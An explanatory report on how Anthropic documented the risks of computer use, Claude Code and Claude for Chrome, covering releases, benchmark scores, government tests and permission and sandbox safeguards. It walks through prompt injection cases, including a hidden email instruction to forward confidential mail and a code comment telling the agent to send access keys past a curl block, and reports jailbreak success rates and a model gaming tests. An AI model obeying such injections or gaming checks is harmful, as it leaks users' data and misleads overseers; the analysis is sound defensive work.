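# How Anthropic documented the risks of computer use, Claude Code and Claude for Chrome

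## What did Anthropic release, and which documents came with it?

Computer use, Claude Code and Claude for Chrome let Anthropic's Claude language models operate a computer. With computer use, Claude views screenshots of a desktop and controls the mouse and keyboard. Claude Code is a programming assistant that edits files and runs commands. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that reads web pages, clicks links and fills in forms. Anthropic, an American AI company, released computer use in October 2024 and the other two during 2025.

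Anthropic releases its major models with a long document on their abilities, tests and limits. It called this document a model card through 2024 and has called it a system card since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It did not publish a separate one for computer use, Claude Code or Claude for Chrome at launch, so readers have to piece together the risks from blog posts, developer guides, help pages and passages in the documents on the underlying models. An *agentic feature* is a product or function that lets a model take actions as well as write text. A *feature document* is any Anthropic post, guide, help page or addendum section that describes the risks of such a feature.

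### How an agent works

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. An agent does this many times over, with a program in between that turns some of the text into actions. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, an early guide for developers, explains the cycle with a sample request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop:

1. The developer's program sends the model the request, along with a list of tools. A tool is an operation that the model may ask for. The guide lists three: one for the screen, mouse and keyboard, one for editing text files, and one for typing commands to the operating system.
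2. If a tool would help, the model replies with a structured request that names the tool and its inputs, for instance a click at a certain point on the screen.
3. The developer's program carries out the click and sends back the result, such as a new screenshot.
4. The model reads the result. It then either asks for another action, which returns the process to step 3, or writes its final answer to the user.

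Anthropic calls the repetition of steps 3 and 4 without user input the "agent loop". The model acts on the computer only through ordinary software, which can refuse an action, log it or ask a person first, so a good part of an agent's safety can lie outside the model. The model also receives only the information that the software sends back. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, a post that accompanied the launch, compared Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook, because Claude gets a series of stills and can miss a notification that appears between two of them.

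Claude Code and Claude for Chrome run on the same loop, in which the model requests an action and receives the result, but they observe and act on different things. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists what each agent can observe and what it can act on. Its *Claude Code* entry gives the same list for both: the file system, operating-system commands, and outside tools that connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In the browser, the model can request to open an email, for example, and receive the email's text.

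### Two added risks

Software in an agent loop may act on a model's output at once, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer remains text until a person does something with it. This makes the model more useful to people with bad intentions, who can leave the clicking and typing to the agent when they want to send spam or commit fraud. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), that computer use might open a new route for such familiar threats. Defences against this kind of misuse by users include refusals by the model and monitoring of accounts.

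Prompt injection differs in that the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document, to make the model act against the user's wishes. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic gave the example of a user who asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message looks like a vendor enquiry but also contains an instruction, in white text invisible to the user, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the model complies, it forwards those emails while the user waits for the drafts.

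The weakness comes from the loop, because the user's request and the vendor's email both reach the model as input and it has to work out which to obey. Anthropic conceded in its developer guide that Claude would sometimes follow commands on web pages or in images even when these conflicted with the user's instructions. A chatbot can encounter the same trick in a document that a user pastes in, but without tools it can do little more than give a bad answer, whereas an agent with access to a mailbox can delete or forward emails.

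Anthropic has not always used "prompt injection" in this sense. The *Model Card Addendum*, which covered the two models launched with computer use in October 2024, defines it as when "a malicious user feeds instructions to a model". That is closer to what security researchers call jailbreaking, where the user tries to persuade the model to break its rules. The companion post on computer use didn't specify who the attacker was and pointed to hostile content on the screen. By the time of the browser extension, Anthropic was plainly writing about third parties. A statement that a model resists "prompt injection" can therefore refer to either kind of attack, depending on the document.

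### Model, software and product

The name Claude can refer to a model, the software around it or a product. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and images and produces text, including requests for tools. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, contains the loop, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the code that performs each action. It also contains many of the safeguards, such as permission prompts, sandboxes that limit which files and network addresses the agent can reach, and classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or actions for attacks or misuse. The product is what a customer uses, and it combines a model, a scaffold, an interface and default settings.

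For computer use, Anthropic trained the model, defined the tools and supplied a reference implementation (a working example with a sample loop and an isolated environment to run it in). Outside developers built their own products, and the safety of each product depended partly on its developer's choices. For Claude Code and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic built both the model and the surrounding software, so it could also test the two together.

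The model inside a product can change while the product keeps its name. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) show that the browser extension's default model became Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October. From 24 November, users could choose either of these or Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code works with any Claude model, according to the AI Agent Index, and its default depends on the customer's subscription. A safety result for one of these products is hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested and which safeguards were switched on.

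When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it measured their coding ability in a simple scaffold with only two tools, a command line and a file editor. Claude Code, which became generally available in the same announcement, is different software from that scaffold, so the scores are only indirect evidence about the product.

Model cards normally describe the model. Anthropic (2024) used the Claude 3 model card to introduce a family of models and to report, among other things, the catastrophic risk assessments it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its later system cards still mostly describe models, although the new name suggests a wider subject. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 briefly describes the model's characteristics and then turns to safety evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports tests of a model before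 its release. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises these documents, Anthropic (2026) asks visitors to select a model, not a product.

The boundary is not strict, because a system card can include tests of a model working in a scaffold. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says that the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet addresses prompt injection in computer use.

Anthropic sometimes publishes an addendum instead of a new card; it supplements an existing card and does not give the full account on its own. Anthropic added one to the Claude 3 model card of March 2024 on 20 June of that year and another on 22 October. It continued the practice after it began calling the documents system cards. The addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 supplements the Claude 4 system card of May 2025 and refers readers to that card for its evaluation methods.

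The AI Agent Index has one field for the risks that a developer evaluated and another for the results. For Claude Code, both fields refer readers to the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The index lists computer use under the name of its model, as *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, and cites the October 2024 addendum as the developer's safety evaluation.

### The releases

Anthropic announced computer use in the same post as two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers could use computer use immediately through Anthropic's API, which lets other programs call the model, and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The developer guide has no date, but its tool names end in 20241022, which ties it to the launch version. Anthropic also released new models with both launches of Claude Code, which the AI Agent Index dates to 24 February and 22 May 2025.

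Anthropic released Claude for Chrome without a new model, so no new system card came with it. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* introduced the extension to 1,000 subscribers of Max, one of the company's paid plans, and referred them to a safety guide in the Help Center. Anthropic then widened access in four steps before the end of the year.

| Date | Feature and release status | Documents alongside |
|---|---|---|
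| 22 October 2024 | Computer use: public beta for developers | Launch post, companion post on development and safety, model card addendum, developer guide |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code: limited research preview | Launch post shared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, system card for that model |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Code: general release | Launch post shared with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, system card for those models |
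| 26 August 2025 | Claude for Chrome: research preview for 1,000 Max subscribers | Launch post, Help Center safety guide |
| 16 September 2025 | Claude for Chrome: preview extended to 10,000 Max subscribers | Release note |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude for Chrome: preview extended to the rest of the Max waitlist | Release note |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude for Chrome: beta for all Max subscribers | Release note, update to the launch post, post on prompt injection defences |
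| 18 December 2025 | Claude for Chrome: beta for all paid plans | Release note, second update to the launch post |

These documents vary widely in length and purpose. A launch post is largely an advertisement, a developer guide contains instructions for programmers building with a feature, and a help page contains advice for users on how to behave. Any of them can still contain serious safety information. On the day of the Chrome launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of the post and the support article to security risks, in a blog entry titled *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (the same title as Anthropic's post). Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed".

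Web pages can also change after publication. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* is a later version of the August post, with the extension's new name throughout and the two updates at the top. It is dated 25 August, but the release notes and Willison's entry both date the launch to 26 August.

### What the release labels mean

A research preview is an early release that the developer presents as unfinished, often to a limited number of users. A beta is open to a wider group but still incomplete. General release, or general availability, means the developer considers the product ready for normal use.

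Anthropic's *Features overview*, a page of its current developer documentation, describes beta features as previews for gathering feedback. Anthropic may restrict access to them, change them significantly or withdraw them, and it does not guarantee them for production (software on which a business depends). It calls generally available features stable and recommends them for production. It can add the qualifier "research preview" to a beta with narrower access or extra constraints. These definitions are from 2026, after the releases in the table, but the order of the stages is older. In its API release notes for August 2024, Anthropic (2024) recorded moving a feature "from beta to general availability".

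Features move through the release stages at different speeds. Anthropic's *API feature overview* still listed computer use as a public beta in July 2025, nine months after launch. Claude Code went from research preview to general release in about three months. The browser extension took about a year, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced its general release in 2026.

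Anthropic also gave different reasons for the two previews. It presented the Claude Code preview mainly as a way to learn how programmers use the tool. It said it was previewing Claude for Chrome for safety, because some vulnerabilities remained and it wanted to fix them before general release.

A release's label is a weak guide to how much documentation to expect. The definitions of beta and general availability cover stability and support, but not safety testing or safety documents. There is a fair case for expecting less documentation with a preview, because the software changes from month to month, so a detailed report soon goes out of date, and because some of the evidence can come only from use. Anthropic gave the second reason for the Chrome pilot, arguing that internal tests could not reproduce how people really browse. A post and a safety guide may be enough for a pilot with 1,000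 volunteers who have read a warning.

That case gets weaker as more people gain access, and the beta label doesn't indicate how many people have it. Computer use was open to outside developers from its first day as a beta. Claude for Chrome was in beta on 24 November 2025, when only Max subscribers could install it, and still in beta on 18 December, when Anthropic opened it to every paid plan. A hidden instruction in an email can do the same damage to a beta tester's mailbox as to anyone else's, so the number of users and what the agent can do are better grounds than the label for deciding how much documentation to ask for.

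## What did Anthropic disclose about computer use in October 2024?

The four documents that Anthropic published with computer use on 22 October 2024 only partly overlap. For example, the companion post, the addendum and the guide all warn about prompt injection, but the launch post does not mention it.

### What each document adds

In the launch post, Anthropic called computer use experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". It advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks, but it also named six companies, including Asana and DoorDash, that were already trying the feature on tasks with dozens or even hundreds of steps. The safety passage is about misuse by customers. Anthropic warned about spam and fraud and announced classifiers to identify when someone is using the feature and whether harm is occurring. It also reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet could remain at AI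 Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models.

According to the companion post, Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during this training for safety reasons. Anthropic was surprised by how quickly Claude applied the skill to other software. Developers in the beta could connect Claude to the live internet, and Anthropic warned that screenshots might then contain prompt injections. The post also reports that while staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

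The launch came two weeks before the November 2024 US elections, and the companion post is the only one of the four documents that describes Anthropic's election precautions. Anthropic monitored requests for election-related activity and had systems to nudge Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites.

The developer guide has the most practical detail. Anthropic warned that Claude may invent screen coordinates, pick the wrong tool or take unexpected actions to solve a problem, and that it sometimes assumes an action has worked without checking. It asked developers to review Claude's actions and logs, tell their users about the risks and get their consent. The main warnings were prominent. On launch day, Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that a big red "Caution" box appeared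 in both the developer documentation and the instructions for Anthropic's demonstration software.

Of the four documents, the addendum comes closest to a system card. It is the only one with full tables of results, findings from misuse tests and an analysis of computer use under the RSP.

### Ability scores without attack scores

Anthropic measured how well Claude could operate a computer with OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in web and desktop applications. Each task starts from a prepared state of the machine, and a script checks the result. Claude saw only screenshots, although OSWorld can also supply a text description of what is on the screen. In the addendum, Anthropic gave these success rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

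| Task category | Humans | Claude, up to 15 steps | Claude, up to 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.00% | 54.2% (34.3–74.1) | 41.7% (22.0–61.4) |
| Office software | 71.79% | 7.7% (2.9–12.5) | 17.9% (11.0–24.8) |
| Daily use | 70.51% | 16.7% (8.4–25.0) | 24.4% (14.9–33.9) |
| Professional software | 73.47% | 24.5% (12.5–36.5) | 40.8% (27.0–54.6) |
| Workflows across applications | 73.27% | 7.9% (2.6–13.2) | 10.9% (4.9–17.0) |
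| Overall | 72.36% | 14.9% (11.3–18.5) | 22% (17.8–26.2) |

The overall score of 14.9% was about twice that of the next-best system, which Anthropic put at 7.8% in the launch post and 7.7% in the companion post. In the launch post, Anthropic credited extra steps for the rise to 22%, but according to the addendum it had also optimised the prompt for the longer runs, so the effect of the extra steps alone is unclear. The drop in the operating-system category may be due to chance, since the category's percentages and intervals fit a set of 24 tasks, of which Claude would have completed 13 with the lower step limit and 10 with the higher one.

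Claude did worst on workflows that span several applications, succeeding about one time in ten even when allowed 50 steps. The launch post's example, filling in a form with data from the user's computer and the web, is this kind of task.

None of the four documents gives an attack success rate, meaning the share of test attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants. To measure one for computer use, a tester would plant instructions in web pages or images, give Claude ordinary tasks that lead it to them, and count how often it follows them. Anthropic had at least some of the material for such a test, since it reported in the addendum that it had built internal test sets of prompt injection attacks. It also reported that it had trained on adversarial interactions and made both new models better at resisting prompt injection. It didn't publish a score from before or after that training,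 so readers can't tell how resistant the models were at either point. Anthropic first published injection rates with a later model.

The addendum gives no figure for prompt injection, although it reports other safety scores. On a set of toxic chat prompts, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly refused 89.2%, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. On harmless prompts from the same collection, it mistakenly refused 5.3%, down from 11.0%. The missing figure is more noticeable because Anthropic was evidently willing to publish a safety result that had got worse.

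The OSWorld score can't replace the missing number, because an attacker can choose an easy task. A hidden instruction may require only a click or two, whereas OSWorld includes long jobs across several programs. Still, an agent that fails about six OSWorld tasks in seven will presumably fail to carry out many attacks as well. Willison later added a note to his launch-day post that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the feature easy to attack through a web page.

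OSWorld also doesn't measure the harm from honest mistakes. It counts a run as a failure whether Claude gives up or deletes the wrong file. The lost screen recording shows that the difference matters, but Anthropic didn't publish how often Claude made damaging errors.

### Prompt injection and the four precautions

The addendum's passage on prompt injection consists of two short paragraphs that fit together badly. The first is about malicious users. Anthropic reports that the models are better at recognising adversarial prompts "from a user" and keeping to the system prompt, but this doesn't cover hostile web pages, the main danger with computer use. In the second, Anthropic recommends four extra precautions for computer use, some of which make little sense against a malicious user. For instance, restricting internet access hardly hinders an attacker who is already typing instructions to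 the model, but it does keep hostile pages off the screen.

Another reason to doubt that the reported improvement applies to text on a screen is that Anthropic claimed it for Claude 3.5 Haiku as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Haiku was to launch as a text-only model that could not read screenshots. The training may still have helped against instructions on web pages, because training a model to resist one kind of hostile text may help it resist others, but Anthropic gave no evidence on whether it did.

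The addendum names the four precautions in a single sentence, and Anthropic expanded on them in the guide:

- **A dedicated virtual machine.** This is a simulated computer, separate from the developer's own, on which Claude should have as few privileges as possible. It limits the damage to files and systems but does not protect an online account to which Claude is logged in.
- **Limited access to sensitive data.** Claude can't leak a password it has never received. The cost is usefulness, since many errands require a login.
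- **Restricted internet access.** The developer lists the web domains that Claude may visit. This keeps out unknown sites, though an approved site can still display reviews, comments or messages from strangers.
- **A human in the loop.** A person confirms actions with real consequences and anything that needs consent, such as a payment, the acceptance of cookies or agreement to terms of service. This works only if the person notices what is wrong, and attention is likely to flag over a task of several hundred steps.

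All four are sensible and together can greatly reduce what an attacker gains, but none makes Claude less likely to obey a hostile instruction once it has read one.

They also leave most of the work to developers. As Willison pointed out, developers had to provide a computer for Claude to use because Anthropic did not host one. The container, or isolated environment, in Anthropic's reference implementation was optional. When a developer requests one of the computer use tools, Anthropic automatically tells Claude that it has access to "a sandboxed computing environment". That is true of the set-up Anthropic recommends, but a careless developer could connect the tools to an ordinary laptop.

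Anthropic asked developers to inform their users of "relevant risks." Developers could warn customers that hostile web pages might take control of the agent, but Anthropic had not given them a figure for how often this happened, with or without the precautions.

### Tests for misuse

Anthropic also ran red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a system cause harm. For the two new models in general, they covered fourteen policy areas in six languages. A separate exercise looked at how people might abuse computer use, and in the addendum Anthropic listed four potential risks from it:

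- **scaled account creation**, or opening online accounts in bulk
- **scaled content distribution**, or posting material in large volumes
- **age assurance bypass**, or getting past a website's age checks
- **abusive form filling**, which the addendum does not explain but which could include flooding a business or public body with false submissions

Anthropic judged none of these "imminent". It did not define the word or report how many tasks the testers tried, how often Claude succeeded or how often it refused. The most likely reason for the judgement is that Claude was still unreliable, which would limit its use to spammers. Anthropic noted in the next paragraph that Claude was not yet on a par with humans at computer tasks. If that was the reason, the judgement would hold only until Claude became more reliable, and Anthropic expected rapid improvement.

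A 15% success rate would be useless to an office worker with one form to complete, but it could be good enough for a spammer opening accounts in bulk, if attempts are cheap and nobody is watching. In the companion post, Anthropic argued that computer use could not yet operate at a scale that would add to existing election risks. It didn't publish the speed or cost figures an outsider would need to check this, though it did warn in the guide that the feature was slow.

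Anthropic's countermeasures match the list fairly well. Anthropic told developers in the guide that it was limiting Claude's ability to create accounts and to generate or share content on social media. The new classifiers would look for other abuse. It is less clear how ready they were, since Anthropic wrote in the addendum that it was still "establishing" several monitoring protocols and mitigations. It published no accuracy figures for the classifiers.

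All four listed risks involve a customer misusing Claude. The findings of this exercise don't include prompt injection, in which the customer is the victim. Elsewhere in the addendum, Anthropic mentions independent third-party red-teaming of computer use, but it doesn't name the testers or attribute any result to them.

### The joint US and UK evaluation

Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their initial findings before its release. They published the findings on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the launch. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes had not shared results of parallel pre-deployment tests before. Anthropic mentioned the tests in both the launch post and the addendum, so a reader could easily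 assume that they covered computer use.

The pre-deployment tests by US AISI and UK AISI did not cover computer use. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises tests in four domains: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Many of the tests used Claude as an agent, but it had no mouse and did not navigate a desktop through screenshots. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) list the agent's tools as a command line, a Python interpreter, file tools and, for cybersecurity tasks, software for analysing compiled programs. The institutes also cautioned that their results did not indicate whether any system was safe to release.

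Their safeguard tests are still somewhat relevant to misuse. UK AISI used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools. Claude complied with 12.9% of the tasks when asked directly, and with 84.4% when UK AISI wrapped the requests in a simple attack template that it had not tuned to the new model. A separate score for how well the agent performed the harmful tasks rose from 5.8% to 70.6%. The person giving the instructions was the attacker, so these tests measure jailbreaking, not prompt injection by a third party. The simulated tools also made the tasks easier than real ones.

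US AISI got similar results in chat, where variants of publicly known jailbreaks led Claude to help with most harmful requests. Both institutes noted that other AI systems had the same weakness. They tested only the model's built-in safeguards, not measures such as account monitoring. If a user can overcome Claude's refusals this easily, protection against misuse of computer use depends heavily on Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring, and there were no public test results for either.

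METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also examined the upgraded model. In an announcement that *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* reproduces, METR said it had independently assessed the model before deployment and that a report would follow. Anthropic acknowledged METR's work in the addendum but gave no results.

### Computer use under the Responsible Scaling Policy

In Section 3.1.4 of the addendum, on catastrophic risk, Anthropic considered whether computer use changed its threat models (accounts of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe) or made its existing tests inadequate. It was "confident" that the tests were adequate for Claude's level of ability at the time, and gave some of its "preliminary reasoning" in three areas.

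For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Anthropic argued that computer use was unlikely to add much extreme risk unless the model also did well enough on tests of relevant knowledge and skills. This is plausible, because a would-be attacker who lacks the scientific knowledge gains little from a model that can operate a computer. But the scores could be too low if Anthropic ran the tests without tools that a real user would have.

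US AISI found an effect of this kind in its biology tests. It asked Claude questions about DNA and protein sequences, with and without access to a Python interpreter that contained biology software. The tools raised Claude's score significantly, to slightly above human experts' score, but had no clear effect on questions about molecular cloning. US AISI and UK AISI also wrote that further tools, including ones with graphical interfaces, would probably improve performance on the benchmark. These results don't overturn Anthropic's conclusion, because the questions were about practical laboratory research, not weapons, and the measured gains came from text tools that developers could already give to Claude. They are still a reason to run the knowledge and skills tests with computer use switched on.

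On cybersecurity, Anthropic claimed that computer use enables little that existing tools do not. The institutes' tests support this, since Claude attempted their hacking challenges through typed commands and did not need a mouse. Anthropic acknowledged that computer use might help novices run attack scripts through a graphical interface, but argued that people who need this much help probably lack the other knowledge required to pose an extreme threat.

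The argument about novices is incomplete, because the model may supply some of the knowledge they lack. UK AISI gave Claude ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Claude solved 90% of the challenges rated as suitable for a technical person without security training. The results on harder challenges support Anthropic's argument, since Claude solved 36% of those at the level of an apprentice in the field and none of the three at practitioner level or above. In late 2024, a novice with Claude was still far from being an extreme threat. This doesn't rule out fraud or account abuse, which can do a lot of harm without being catastrophic.

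The third area, autonomy, concerns models that could do complex work without human direction. Anthropic used software engineering tests as an early indicator of this ability, and it argued that visual computer use was not "on the critical path" to such engineering. Its own results fit this argument, since Claude solved 49.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, by editing and running code without operating a desktop. If a model must be a strong engineer before it can be dangerously autonomous, weak engineering results are enough to rule out the danger, even if the model is good at visual computer use.

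Autonomy may involve more than engineering. A system operating without human direction might also need to open accounts, rent servers or get through checks meant for people, which are tasks done in a browser. Anthropic's misuse testers had identified account creation and bypassing age checks as potential risks, but the addendum does not discuss whether those findings are relevant to autonomy.

Anthropic reported no measurements specific to computer use in any of the three areas. It could have checked this directly by running the same dangerous-capability tests with and without the screen tools, much as US AISI did with its biology software. The tests might well have shown little difference, since an agent that scores 14.9% on OSWorld is unlikely to gain much from a desktop. Still, "confident" is a strong word for a conclusion supported only by argument. Anthropic did test the upgraded model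 more generally for all three risks and found stronger abilities in each, though none that required ASL-3 safeguards. It noted that the new models had not triggered the full evaluation protocol in the RSP.

### The case for releasing early

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it argued in a companion post that the feature mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, and does not fundamentally increase those skills. The danger would then depend on the underlying model. Computer use might worsen the risks of a future model that needed ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, but Anthropic's models at the time needed only ASL-2. Anthropic therefore judged it better to introduce computer use with those models and deal with safety problems "before the stakes are too high" than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

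There are good reasons to release early. Some problems appear only when many people use a system for purposes its developer didn't foresee, and monitoring tools improve with real examples of abuse. Developers also need practice building isolated environments and approval steps. Waiting would have delayed all of this until mistakes could do more harm.

But the ASL grades measure catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and prompt injection harms people at any grade. The stakes were low by the RSP's standard, but an agent could still lose a user's money or send their confidential files to a stranger. Anthropic partly acknowledged this by saying that its main concern was present-day harm, but its argument for the timing relies on the ASL grade.

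The argument also supports an early release, but it doesn't show that the release had to be open to every developer. Anthropic could have learned a lot by closely observing a small group, the approach it took ten months later with the Claude for Chrome pilot. Computer use went to developers, who could be expected to read technical warnings, while the browser extension went to consumers. But the products those developers built could reach consumers too, which is presumably why Anthropic asked for informed consent.

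Finally, releasing early to learn helps only if Anthropic learns the lessons before the more dangerous models arrive, and a feature is hard to withdraw once customers have built on it. Anthropic carried computer use over to its next generations of models. *Computer use*, a later edition of its developer guide, lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the Claude 4 models as compatible, and its first precaution is still to use a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges.

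## What did Anthropic disclose about Claude Code?

In the February 2025 post that launched Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that the tool could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, use command-line tools, and upload code to GitHub, where developers store and share software. Anthropic said it would do this while "keeping you in the loop at every step". The post's "Building responsibly" passage covers only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and computer use, not Claude Code.

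Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* has no section on Claude Code either. Its prompt injection test includes some coding tasks, but it appears under "Computer Use" and both illustrated examples take place in a web browser. The most relevant part for programmers is section 6, on the model's "excessive focus on passing tests". Section 6.2 gives recommendations for agentic coding. This problem is a form of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. A coding agent might write a function that returns the answers a test expects and fails on everything else. Asking for permission before each edit offers little protection, because the edit looks like an ordinary fix.

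### Permissions in the preview and general release

Anthropic described the tool's safeguards in its technical documentation. For the preview, Anthropic put them in the general overview page, along with installation instructions and tips on line breaks. Under "Security and privacy by design" it listed four points, but only one of them, a direct connection to Anthropic's servers, is about security or privacy. The others describe features, such as the ability to edit files. A table further down is more informative:

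| Action | Needs approval? | Effect of "Yes, don't ask again" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | No | Not applicable |
| Running shell commands | Yes | Permanent for that command in that project folder |
| Editing or creating files | Yes | Lasts until the session ends |

Shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, can delete files, install software or send data elsewhere. This makes them the riskiest of the three kinds of action, yet they are the only kind that a user could approve permanently.

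Anthropic also listed four safeguards against prompt injection: the permission system, "context-aware analysis" to detect harmful instructions, sanitisation of user input, and a block on commands such as `curl` and `wget`, which fetch content from the web. It described each in one line and gave no test results. It added that no system is completely immune to attack.

Users could turn off all permission prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting. Anthropic's instructions limited its use to containers "without internet", but nobody could follow this literally because Claude Code needs a connection to reach the model. The same page offers a container for use with the setting, with a firewall that only allows connections to a short list of sites, including GitHub. This is much safer than an open connection, but anyone can publish on GitHub, so hostile text could still reach an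 unsupervised agent.

By 25 May 2025, three days after the general release, Anthropic had given the security material its own page, *Manage permissions and security*. A private clipping of the page from that day has the same permission table, four safeguards and container instructions. The main addition is a tool for fetching web pages, which requires approval. General release therefore added little to Claude Code's own safety documentation, though Anthropic reported tests of malicious coding requests in its model system cards.

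By September, Anthropic's *Security* page had grown considerably. It described "strict read-only permissions by default" and said that Claude Code could write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. New projects required a trust check, and suspicious commands needed approval even if the user had approved them before. Claude Code also processed fetched web pages in a separate context window to keep hostile instructions out of the main conversation. Anthropic made users responsible for reviewing code and commands before approving them, and said it did not audit the outside tools that users connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

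The page also says that Anthropic requires approval for shell commands, without mentioning exceptions. Pete Freitag, an outside developer, found that several commands ran without a prompt, and he could not find a list of them in the documentation. In one version, he could use the file-comparison command `diff` to display a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, even though he had blocked Claude Code from reading it. A later version asked for permission first.

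### The sandbox and the web version

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published on 20 October 2025, explained why the company wanted fewer prompts. People who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's solution was a sandbox that sets limits in advance and lets Claude run commands freely within them.

The sandbox prevents commands from changing files outside the working folder. It also sends internet traffic through a separate program, which allows connections to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any script or program that a command starts. Both are necessary because an agent with open internet access could send private files away, and an agent that could change system files might remove the network restrictions.

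Anthropic claimed that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated" and that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. But according to its technical documentation, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer by default, and approving a broad domain such as github.com could give an attacker a way to extract data. If the keys are readable and GitHub is approved, protecting them depends on Claude not uploading them there. The sandbox also can't stop an injected instruction from making Claude add a flaw to the project's code, since Claude needs to be able to edit that code.

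Users had to turn on the sandbox with the command `/sandbox`. Documentation from 2026 describes further limits:

- If the sandbox cannot start, Anthropic says, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has changed the setting.
- It covers shell commands but not everything else in a session. To put the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) behind the same boundary, Anthropic tells users to run the whole program in an isolated environment.
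- A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a post from May 2026, the company acknowledged that a persuasive injection or a careless approval could get a command to run outside.

Anthropic launched Claude Code on the web in the same October post. This version runs on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, so a bad command cannot damage the user's computer. The user's GitHub credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Claude gets a limited substitute credential, and a separate service checks each GitHub operation before attaching the real one. Anthropic added a section on the web version to the security page, and that section also describes restricted network access, activity logs and automatic deletion of the virtual machine after the session.

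### One task from start to finish

Suppose that in late October 2025 a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test in a project downloaded from GitHub. A comment in one of the files contains a hidden instruction to send the developer's access keys to an outside address. The safeguards in Anthropic's *How we approach security* would apply as follows:

1. **Opening the project.** Claude Code asks the developer to confirm trust in the new folder. Someone who wants the test fixed will probably say yes without having read every file. The check does not appear at all when Claude Code runs non-interactively, for example as part of a script.
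2. **Reading the code.** Claude needs no approval to read files, so the hidden instruction reaches the model without a prompt. At this point, protection depends on the model's training and any automatic analysis.
3. **Editing a file.** Claude Code asks before making the change, and the developer can inspect it. In "Accept Edits" mode, further edits go through without individual approval.
4. **Running the test.** Claude Code asks before running the command. Approving a test command also approves whatever code the test contains, and Claude may have just edited that code. With the sandbox on, the command can run without a prompt but cannot change files outside the project folder.
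5. **Sending the keys.** If Claude obeys the instruction and tries to use `curl`, the default block stops it. A script that does the same thing may get past a rule that looks for `curl`, leaving the developer to spot it in the approval prompt. The sandbox would stop the script and ask about the unfamiliar address, but it would allow an upload to an address that the developer has already approved.
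6. **Pushing the fix.** Claude Code asks before it uploads the code to GitHub, unless the developer has already approved that command permanently. If the developer has missed a flaw in the code, it can now reach other people who use the project.

The prompts protect only a developer who can recognise a bad command and is still paying attention. The sandbox does not rely on attention in the same way, but someone still has to choose the approved domains and answer requests for new ones.

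### Changes to the security page

Anthropic has rewritten the security page several times. Dated copies show roughly when each change appeared:

| Copy | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Preview, early 2025 | Security section within the overview page |
| 25 May 2025 | Separate page, still without a folder limit on writing |
| September 2025 | Folder limit, trust checks and user responsibility |
| 27 October 2025 | Sandbox and web version |
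| 24 August 2026 | Separate rules for "Manual" and "auto" modes |
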